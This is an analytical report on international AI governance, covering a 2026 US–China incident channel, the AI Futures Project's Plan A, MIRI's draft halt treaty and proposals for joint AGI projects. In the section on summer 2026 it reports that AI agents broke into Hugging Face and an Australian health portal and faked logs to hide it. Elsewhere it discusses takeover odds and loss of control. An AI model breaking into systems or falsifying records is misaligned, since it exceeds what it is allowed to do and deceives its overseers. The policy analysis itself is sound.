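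The Chernobyl disaster suggests that existing institutions help governments reach agreement after a crisis. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted a convention requiring them to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on such reports the year before, so negotiators already had a text to work from.

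Chatham House therefore wants governments to prepare now. They would draft treaties in advance, in separable parts, with agreed "red lines" that trigger a response. The United States had a draft limiting certain refrigerant gases ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016. Governments would also give AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, and engineers would build shutdown procedures and ways to distribute fixes quickly. Companies hold most of the information about failures, so they would need trusted channels to governments before anything went wrong. Diplomats would need private lines to each other, and officials would need to know how to explain an accident without causing panic.

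Leicht similarly recommends keeping narrow proposals "in the drawer", written so that tired leaders at a crisis summit could adopt some parts and drop others. He would also do more to inform countries that might mediate, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India. His model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which addressed one danger from one country and had Chinese and Russian support, though it did not last. He warns against repeating the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators sidelined experts because the public wanted Germany punished.

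A rough calculation shows how much preparation might be worth. Suppose alarming but survivable accidents happen at random about once a year, and an irreversible disaster about once every five years. The chance that an accident comes first, and that governments then finish an agreement before the disaster, is

λ / (λ + μ) × e<sup>−μT</sup>

where λ is the monthly rate of accidents, μ the monthly rate of disasters and *T* the number of months needed to reach agreement. If negotiators need 24 months, the chance is 56 per cent. If a ready draft cuts this to six months, it is 75 per cent. If only one accident in three is alarming enough to move governments, the figures fall to 42 and 57 per cent. The rates are invented, but preparation helps noticeably in both cases.

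### The summer and autumn of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) repeatedly got into outside computer systems without permission. VOA reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and then faked log entries to cover their tracks. Australian officials later blamed an OpenAI agent for a break-in at a government portal for health data.

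American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade negotiations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the two countries' first AI dialogue, although officials from both had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive.

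After the summit, the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The dialogue is to meet next by November. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel the next day as part of an eight-point consensus, which also covered tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. The ministry said it respected the American wording but kept calling the technology artificial intelligence, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

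Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the American side in the preparatory talks, described the aims more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

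Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control. News accounts of the meeting describe no separate session of the dialogue and no working incident channel, so it is unclear whether the promised November round went beyond the leaders' own talks.

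Bessent announced the main result on American television the next day. The two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how it would work. Xi and Biden's 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons covered fewer decisions, but it was in writing and bound the two governments more.

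On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super", but he gave no details. This was a change of tone from September, when he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he was under pressure at home from technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

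This sequence fits Leicht's argument reasonably well. AI systems did something alarming, and within months two governments that had made little progress on AI agreed on a narrow response. But their leaders were already meeting repeatedly over trade and needed results to announce, so they might have agreed on a dialogue anyway. Chatham House's conditions help explain why the response was small. The best-known accident involved American agents and an American company, so the two powers did not suffer equally, and they had no joint institution ready to handle it.

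### What the incident channel leaves undefined

The September announcement did not specify which incidents would require a message or what the message would have to contain, as Berkowitz points out. The experts VOA interviewed differed on the threshold. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country would probably count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify under Triolo's test but perhaps not under Chan's, and the breach in Australia might not qualify under either.

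It is also unclear whether the channel covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes between the two and says that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Triolo expects each country to need technical staff to run the line and a domestic system that makes AI companies report incidents, because a government can't share incidents it doesn't know about. The United States has begun to build such a system through its Super Intelligence Force, and the signatories of the White House Accord have promised a timetable for controls that stop models from entering systems unexpectedly, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

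The convention that followed Chernobyl is much more specific. It lists the facilities it covers, limits the duty to accidents that could matter for another state's safety, and requires reports to include details such as the time, place and nature of the accident. The shared definitions Liu Chong proposes would begin to do the same for AI.

Even with clear definitions, a government would have reasons to stay silent. Reporting an accident is embarrassing and may reveal what a model can do. Let *r* be that cost, *d* the chance that the rival would notice the accident anyway, and *L* the expected harm if it noticed and suspected an attack. Reporting is worthwhile if

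*r* < *dL*.

Suppose the harm to a government from reporting an accident, *r*, is 2, and the harm from being caught hiding one, *L*, is 10. If an American AI agent has broken into a Chinese hospital network and China has an 80 per cent chance of tracing it, the expected harm from silence is 8, so Washington should report. If a model has escaped its controls inside an American laboratory and China has a 10 per cent chance of finding out, the expected harm from silence is only 1, so Washington does better to say nothing. The reporting channel is therefore most useful for accidents that cross a border, and least useful for the near misses inside laboratories that might teach the other side most. Soviet leaders made a similar choice in 1986, when they said nothing publicly about Chernobyl until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation two days later.

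Governments may also refuse to use a channel when relations are worst. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful in tense periods, depending on how well it protects sensitive information.

### A first step or the limit

Optimists think the channel could lead to larger agreements. Sisson told VOA that she expected no breakthrough in November but that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for a détente based on AI arms control and compares the present with the years around the Cuban Missile Crisis. After the crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and a partial ban on nuclear tests that August,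 but they did not agree to limit the weapons themselves until 1972.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both still think they can gain from competing. In the earlier bargaining example, a follower's belief that it could catch up also ruled out a deal. McGuire still values the talks as a way for both governments to understand the risks and build some confidence.

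Since September, the optimists have looked right on subjects that don't affect the American lead, and McGuire has looked right so far on those that do. The agenda grew from incidents to testing methods and military decisions in two months. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

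A published list of reportable incidents, named contact offices or a trial message would show that the arrangement was growing. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, which gives them an early opportunity to take one of these steps.

### Rehearsing the race

In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies over several years of imagined AI progress, practising decisions that no government has yet had to make. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported what facilitators had observed in 43 games over four years. International agreements came up repeatedly, but players had trouble making them robust. Races to develop AI were destabilising, and unexpected crises could sharply change the course of a game.

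This matches the idea that shocks create opportunities, but it is weak evidence about real governments. The report draws on facilitators' observations, so it does not measure how much more often players cooperated after a crisis than before one. Even if the 43 games were a random sample, an outcome seen in half of them would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The players were also not defending real careers or countries. The exercises are more useful for finding gaps in a draft agreement than for predicting whether anyone would sign it.

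### When a crisis makes agreement harder

Waiting for a crisis works only if the first big one leaves time to respond. If a system escaped control for good, governments could learn nothing useful from it. Smaller accidents may not change their minds either. Leicht thinks a wake-up call is becoming less likely as policymakers get used to AI progress. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, speaking about military AI, told VOA that deadly mistakes would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Delay would also make a pause harder to police, because in Gan's model a cheater with more chips catches up faster.

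Governments may also blame a rival instead of the technology. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Officials who think this way will see the next attack as a reason to race. During COVID-19, accusations between countries helped prevent the cooperation that the disaster's scale seemed to require. An incident channel that supplied reliable facts faster would help, and it might matter most in the first hours after an accident, before leaders had committed themselves to an explanation.

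A crisis can also make governments want a dangerous technology more. The bombing of Hiroshima showed the world how dangerous nuclear weapons were, and Stalin responded by speeding up his own bomb project. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, but the Soviet Union also went from a few dozen intercontinental missiles to about 1,500 over the following decade.

Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a state can come to fear catastrophe more and yet be less willing to accept restraint. Suppose two states are evenly matched, with σ = 0.1, and one of them puts both the winner's advantage, *W*, and the cost of catastrophe, *C*, at 0.6. It is just willing to join a mutual pause, which requires a *C* of at least 0.55. A crisis then doubles its *C* to 1.2 but also convinces it that the winner would take everything, which raises *W* to 1. The pause now requires a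 *C* of at least 1.6, so the state refuses.

The effect of an accident therefore depends partly on what governments learn from it. A cyberattack that worked exactly as intended would mostly raise *W*. Agents that broke into an American company during an American safety exercise, and then falsified the logs, are better evidence that their owners could lose control of them.

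## Slowdown agreements designed for reluctant states

Governments that wanted to slow AI down after an accident could start from two existing proposals for an agreement between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, from July 2026, would let AI keep advancing slowly under joint inspection. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), from November 2025, would stop frontier development. Both are designed for two governments that distrust each other.

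### What each side gives up under Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a year-by-year story and calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the 90-page scenario, as Hamamoto (2026) summarises it in *What Is AI 2040?*, an American president proposes a deal in 2029. China accepts because its leaders fear job losses, social unrest, rogue AI and what the United States might do with superintelligence.

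In the first year, the owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold. The duty first applies to companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100 chips. Within a year it covers every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100s. Each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops while engineers fit devices that can show whether a data centre is training a model, but companies can keep running the models they already have. Anyone who hands in untraced chips gets cash and an amnesty.

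By the end of that year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the plan, puts the hidden share at 1.5 per cent. If 2,800 H100s are 0.001 per cent of the total, 1 per cent is 2.8 million. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme using the hidden chips would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

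Training then resumes on agreed terms.

| Term | What a government gives up | Why it might agree |
|---|---|---|
| Declared and inspected data centres | Secrecy about its compute | It learns what its rival has |
| Publication of almost all AI research | Its lead in algorithms, which costs the United States most | China can catch up, and outsiders can spot unsafe methods |
| A capability ceiling that both sides raise together | The chance to pull ahead | It cannot fall behind, and its economy keeps growing |
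| Compute and robots split 35/20/45 between the United States, China and everyone else | Freedom to expand as it likes | The United States keeps the largest national share, China gains on it, and other states get something for joining |
| New data centres within the rival's reach | The security of its most valuable machines | The rival's machines are just as exposed |

Under the last term, a government that started a race would lose much of its own compute at the outset. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its machines there to stop the United States from taking them. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed.

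This threat is weakest at the start, when trust is lowest, because the rule covers only new data centres. If the world's stock of compute quadrupled each year, three-quarters of it would be in exposed places after one year and 94 per cent after two. The scenario first describes the arrangement as working in 2034, five years after the talks begin.

Robots are on the list because AI-run industry could set off its own arms race. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review on LessWrong, expects the limit on robots to be the hardest term to negotiate. A per-person limit would shrink China's lead in robots, while Washington would object to a limit based on each country's existing numbers. The reviewer would leave robots out of the first deal.

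American voters would get a payment funded by fees on compute and robots, starting at $45,000 per adult in 2032 and reaching about $1 million by 2035. People in other countries would get $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, which the authors call "a concession to political reality". The payments depend on the American economy growing by about 50 per cent in 2032. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that any realistic scenario includes such growth. If he is right, the deal would have much less to offer voters.

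The plan lets AI keep advancing, partly in the expectation that a deal to halt progress would collapse. Astral Codex Ten adds that a secret programme would gain ground every year during a halt, and that dangerous training may eventually need so few chips that inspectors could not find them. The two countries would therefore train AI up to the level of top human experts by 2035, pause, and use those systems for safety research before moving towards superintelligence around 2040.

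### The authors' own odds

Five of the plan's six authors estimated the probability that the United States would take each of several courses, and their estimates for Plan A range from 3 to 15 per cent. These are personal judgments rather than the output of a model. Hamamoto takes them from a supplement by one of the authors, Eli Lifland, who also estimated how each course would turn out if the United States tried it from early 2029.

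| Course | Five authors' odds that it happens | Lifland's chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown with China (Plan A) | 3–15% | 72% |
| Sabotage of Chinese AI projects | 8–15% | 50% |
| Domestic regulation without a deal | 8–25% | 45% |
| The leading company slows down by itself | 10–20% | 40% |
| A race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

On Lifland's figures, shifting ten percentage points of probability from the race to the verified slowdown would reduce the overall risk of a takeover by 4.7 points. This is a reason to promote the slowdown even though it will probably never happen. People less worried about a race would estimate a smaller benefit. Ryan Greenblatt, the most optimistic of the five, puts the chance of avoiding a takeover in a race at 55 per cent.

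Friedman also reports the authors' estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. He does not explain how they reached it. Lifland has put the same risk at 35 to 40 per cent within five years, with wide error bars, and attributes about half of it to outright collapse. If the risk stayed constant, his figure would rise to between 58 and 64 per cent over ten years. Both estimates can be right only if a deal that survived its first five years faced a risk of just 13 to 20 per cent in the next five.

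The deal would have to become more stable over time, and the authors expect better AI to help. Their scenario has reliable lie detectors by 2037, which would make it hard for officials to hide cheating. The LessWrong reviewer gives them about a 70 per cent chance of arriving in time. If both sets of odds are right, Plan A has roughly a 2 to 8 per cent chance of starting and then surviving intact for ten years.

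### Stopping instead of slowing down

MIRI's draft treaty proposes a halt, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed in 2022. Developers would have to declare runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations and let inspectors monitor them. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be at a monitored site. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using today's AI. The drafters think the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it now, but admit that the political will does not yet exist.

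The two designs would appeal to different governments. A ban would not require Washington to publish American research, so the United States would keep more of its lead. Beijing would have less chance to catch up, though it would no longer have to fear an American superintelligence. A ban would also leave less to argue about. Under Plan A, regulators would repeatedly have to judge whether the next model was safe enough, while the companies that built it pressed them to approve it. But a ban would offer governments no comparable growth to share, and its inspectors would have to find much smaller groups of chips.

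The AI Futures Project lists a ban among the alternatives to Plan A and is sympathetic to it, but still prefers Plan A because it thinks a ban could collapse into another race within about a decade. Researchers would by then have made less progress on safety, because they would have had only older, weaker models to study. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, doubts that Plan A would work as written, according to Zvi, but thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a ban.

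Much of this disagreement is about how long governments would keep to an agreement. If a ban could last for decades, Plan A's extra speed would add danger for little benefit. If any deal is likely to fail within ten years, the amount of safety research done before then matters more.

### How a limit is supposed to end

In the paper on limits and exit discussed earlier, Finke asks what would have to happen before governments relaxed a cap on training. They would have to agree on why they imposed it. A government worried about losing control of AI would want the cap lifted once researchers could show that stronger systems were safe, but one worried about mass unemployment or military imbalance might not. Suppose Washington signed out of fear of losing control and Beijing out of fear of American dominance. A breakthrough in safety research would then give Washington a reason to lift the cap,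 but Beijing, if still behind, would want to keep it.

Existing treaties offer little help in deciding when an AI slowdown agreement should end. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that defined the point at which it would have achieved its purpose and would end. Most only deal with members that want to leave early. The obvious ways to define such a point for an AI agreement all have weaknesses.

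| The cap loosens when | Does it track the danger? | Is it easy to verify? | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Poorly | Yes | Developers prepare to race as soon as it expires |
| Safety research and public preparations reach an agreed standard | Well | Partly | Companies aim to meet the standard without removing the danger |
| AI causes no serious incidents for a time | Partly | Yes | Someone who wants to keep the cap stages an incident |
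| States set up a joint global AI project | Partly | Yes | A state whose membership is required refuses to join |

MIRI's draft agreement would require three things before the halt could end: expert consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong protection against misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. These conditions guard against ending the halt too soon, but a government that wanted development to resume might fear that it never would.

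Finke proposes postponing the question. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would need the signatories' approval. If the signatories could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states agreed to study the ozone problem before committing to cuts. Finke's limits, however, would apply from the start, because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion.

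A fixed term makes joining less frightening, but it weakens the deal towards the end. Suppose each month of mutual restraint is worth 1 to a state, and cheating brings a single gain of 6 but ends the deal. The state gains more by complying while more than six months remain. After that it gains more by cheating, and a rival that expects this has reason to cheat first. An option to extend the deal helps, because if the chance of another two years is better than one in four, a state still expects more than 6 from complying on the last day. Five years may be too long for a full pause anyway, since the pause in Gan's example stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months.

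States might also leave the agreement early. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no state outside the agreement could build frontier AI. Even without that right, the general law of treaties lets a state withdraw after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and Finke thinks a serious new competitor outside the agreement might qualify.

### Two agreements that did not last

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, had clear exit rules. It was set to run for ten years from 2011, could be extended once by up to five years, and let either side withdraw on three months' notice. In 2023 Russia instead suspended its participation, a step the treaty did not provide for, while promising to stay within the limits on warheads. As the treaty was about to lapse, Alexander Yermakov, an analyst at the Primakov Institute in Moscow, noted that nobody had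 fully implemented it for quite some time. An Atlantic Council (2026) brief examined Putin's offer to keep the main limits for another year. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. The Trump administration has since signalled that it wants wider talks that include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026).

The extension gave New START the full 15 years its text allowed, longer than the decade or so Plan A needs. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, but the limits stayed in force for almost six more years. An AI limit would probably not survive so well without inspectors, because a few months of secret training might matter, while a few extra warheads hardly matter to a country that already has more than a thousand deployed.

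The Iran nuclear deal ended sooner, and for a different reason. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to ship out nearly all its enriched uranium. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits, but Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, a little over two years after the deal took effect. One of his complaints was that important limits would expire. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them in stages.

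Good verification could not save the Iran deal from a new president who did not want it. Plan A would have the same problem, since its inspections are meant to replace trust. The United States could also restore sanctions within months, while Iran needed years to rebuild its stockpile. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to ask for the few benefits that a later president could not take back, such as published research.

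### Objections to Plan A

The plan describes in detail how governments would count chips, but barely covers how they would settle disputes. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a joint ban. The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that treaties exist largely to replace this sort of bargaining with rules. Governments that had made their economies vulnerable to each other would want to know what steps would have to come before anyone started destroying data centres. The post adds that any procedure acceptable to one side would probably be unacceptable to the other.

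One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He argued that transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments handled each dispute as it came up. The critic answered that leaving the procedure open would itself deter governments, because giving a rival power over their economies is a concrete danger, while the danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain.

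The Iran deal suggests that procedures help less than the critic hopes. It had a joint commission, deadlines for complaints and a way to bring back United Nations sanctions without a veto, but the United States left without using any of them. Most disputes would be smaller, though, and a default rule could settle some of them. If new training methods were banned until both sides approved them, a company that discovered one would have to prove its case. The worried government would instead have to offer something in return for a ban if new methods were allowed until both sides objected. Neither rule needs a neutral judge, but each favours one side.

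Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places and ignores their interests as states. Canada would host Chinese data centres precisely because American forces could seize them there. Zvi quotes a reader who cannot imagine Canadian voters agreeing, and replies that getting their agreement is not an especially hard part of the plan as long as the economics work. There is some precedent for this, since Western European governments accepted American nuclear missiles in the 1980s despite huge protests and the risk of becoming targets, but they did so to deter an enemy of their own. Mongolia lies between China and Russia and has no obvious reason to offend either, so it would probably want security guarantees as well as money.

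Exposed data centres might also invite a first strike. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. Friedman points out that the data centres would be easy to seize or destroy, so a nervous government might act before it lost the chance. Suppose each side has 10 units of compute within the other's reach. The United States attacks first and captures 3 units intact, China captures 1 in return, and the rest are destroyed. The United States ends up 7 units worse off and China 9. Both have lost compute, but a government that cared mainly about its relative position might consider this a success.

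The AI Futures Project's September 2026 summary calls for self-destruct switches in data centres. If the switches worked reliably, a rival would have nothing left to capture. But a state that could hack its rival's switches might destroy the rival's compute without risking its own. A false alarm is perhaps less likely to cause disaster than Friedman fears. For example, an owner that values its machines at 10, and would lose a further 10 if the rival captured them, should destroy them only if it thinks capture is more likely than not.

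The scenario also assumes that an American president could quickly take charge of private companies. Friedman replies that "an election mandate is not an administrative apparatus". Laboratories and data centres belong to private owners, Congress controls the money, and courts would hear the companies' complaints. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued instead that a government frightened enough to make this deal would not leave superintelligence in private hands, and that the Defense Production Act of 1950 would let it take over the companies.

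The reader's argument about motive is more convincing than the one about law. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs. The Act could therefore support the declarations in Plan A's first year, but probably not a general ban on training.

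Even with perfect monitoring, people could still make bad decisions. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that most of the failures imagined in the plan itself are human ones. Regulators defer to companies, officials approve models that are riskier than they think, or a leader pushes ahead and dares others to stop him. The monitoring is also not ready. Friedman reports that the project's own assessment lists essential work on inspections and reporting as not started or not on track.

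### Small steps

Friedman regards Plan A as a distant possible endpoint and would start with much less. The two governments would notify each other of certain events, open some declared civilian data centres to limited visits, and run common tests for a few catastrophic capabilities. They would choose reversible concessions, let a third party help settle disputes, and agree on notice periods for withdrawal. Domestic laws would help the arrangements survive a change of government.

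Small agreements have led to large ones before. The Montreal Protocol set binding cuts only two years after governments signed the Vienna Convention. It helped that scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole soon after the signing. American and Soviet officials began inspections under the INF Treaty in 1988 and used that experience in START I three years later.

The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 was less encouraging. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, whose radioactive fallout had frightened the public. Governments moved their tests underground, and public pressure faded. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing. States did not agree on a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

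Whether a first step leads to a larger treaty seems to depend on whether it produces something the treaty can use and how much demand for the treaty remains. The INF inspections gave both sides skills and records that a larger treaty could use, while the test ban removed the most visible harm and so much of the demand for a larger treaty. An AI incident channel could have either effect. Detailed reports would give governments evidence of what goes wrong, but a channel that mainly reassured the public could make further limits less urgent.

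Small steps also take time, and each can fail. If a full agreement needed five steps and each had a 70 per cent chance of succeeding, all five would have a 17 per cent chance, slightly above the top of the authors' range for Plan A. At 60 per cent per step, the chance would be 8 per cent. A process that stopped halfway would at least leave its earlier steps in place. But five steps of 18 months each would take seven and a half years, and Daniel Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that he saw about a 50 per cent chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, most of the steps would come too late, and so might Plan A, whose talks begin in 2029. Governments that expect slower progress have time to go step by step, though they will also feel less need to.

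In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved towards a gradual approach, suggesting that the United States might begin with domestic rules and extend them abroad later. One option is to require companies to use perhaps 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for open safety work. Another would let them automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group argues that American restraint would also slow China, which would have fewer strong models to learn from. The United States could start without China's consent and relax the rules if China did not respond. This would avoid the hardest negotiations at first, but the United States would have to act before it knew whether China would do the same.

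Greenblatt thinks a partial version of Plan A would still be useful as long as it kept verification and strong transparency. Friedman also wants more research on verification and limited access to civilian data centres. Both could therefore support an early joint count of chips at declared civilian sites. The count would not limit anyone's training and would reveal little about the models. It would be harder later, because every month adds new chips and more sales that nobody can trace.

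## Joint development projects and who would join them

A joint development project would give several states a shared AI programme, whereas a slowdown agreement leaves each state with its own. In the most ambitious versions of a joint project, the members would stop building frontier AI outside it.

The main proposals differ in who owns the project, who votes and who pays. The philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a treaty organisation in which the United States holds a narrow majority. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes letting foreigners buy shares in an American company. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western AI companies. *A Blueprint for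 Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project without the United States or China.

| Design | Owners | Votes | Who pays | Why a government would enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's project | Member states, with some shares for companies | By shareholding, 52 per cent American | Members, in proportion to their shares | Washington keeps most of the control, and the others get some |
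| Bostrom's company | Shareholders around the world | By class of share | Mostly private investors | Foreign states get profits and a vote without a treaty |
| Allied partnership | The United States, allies and companies | Joint decisions under American leadership | Governments and companies | Shared costs, and access to allies' chips and researchers |
| Middle-power project | Member states | Members oversee an independent management | Members, in money, computing time or data | Less dependence on American and Chinese models |

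### A majority for Washington

MacAskill calls his proposed organisation "Intelsat for AGI", after the body that built a global satellite network. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill assumes that Washington would refuse China as a founder, and he leaves Taiwan out so that China might join later as an ordinary member.

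Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations unless the project approved it and could check that the model would not meaningfully automate AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft treaty, because MacAskill wants a monopoly rather than a halt. The project would hire one or more companies, pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and eventually build superintelligence. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but the project would be far enough ahead of its competitors to pause for months at dangerous moments.

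A country outside the project would be "in good standing" if it kept to the training limit and did not attack members. It would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI against its sovereignty. Outsiders not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. These terms would be temporary, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

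The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be for countries in good standing, and other members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

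Suppose Washington wants to deploy a new model and all 100 shares carry a vote. It has 52 votes and needs 67. The other eight founders have 15 between them, so all eight would have to agree unless Washington found votes elsewhere. If they hold equal shares, one refusal would leave it with about 65.

| Decision | Can the United States pass it alone? | Who can block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Only the United States |
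| Major, under the proposal | No | The United States, any four founders, or countries with more than a third of the votes |
| Major, under the draft treaty | Possibly | The United States, or countries with more than a third of the votes |

The draft treaty published with the proposal omits the rule about six of the nine founders. Without it, the allies could lose their veto. Companies and individuals that buy shares get no votes, and shares for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, since the draft lists influence as a benefit of membership. If 22 of the 100 shares had no vote, America's 52 would be two-thirds of the remaining 78, enough to take every major decision alone. The smaller founders would have good reason to insist on the rule.

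They would also get physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and every founding country's leader would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed.

MacAskill's plan serves American interests mainly by leaving Washington in charge of everyday decisions. The United States would also share the cost with its allies, recruit foreign researchers who might not help build a purely American AGI, and get priority access to advanced chips. If it refused to join, the allies could withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China, or close their markets to American AI. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today. He thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close, and that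 the threats need not be very credible because the allies would be asking for so little.

The United States would make a modest saving. Countries in good standing get their shares free, so if the other shareholders paid for those shares in proportion to their own holdings, the United States would pay about 58 per cent of the cost for 52 per cent of the shares.

### Shares in place of a treaty

Bostrom's main example is a single American company, AGI Corp, although he also allows for several competing ones. Foreign governments, investment funds and citizens could buy its shares, up to perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. He would encourage rivals such as China to invest. The US government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

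In Bostrom's model, a foreign state relies mostly on property law and the other owners, rather than on an American promise as it would under a treaty. A president who seized AGI Corp would also be taking the savings of American voters and donors, who would resist in Congress and in court. The company could make seizure less rewarding by keeping some of its data centres and model weights abroad. It could also give foreign governments cryptographic keys and run its data centres only while enough of them approved. With nine key-holders and a minimum of four approvals, six countries would have to withhold approval to stop the data centres.

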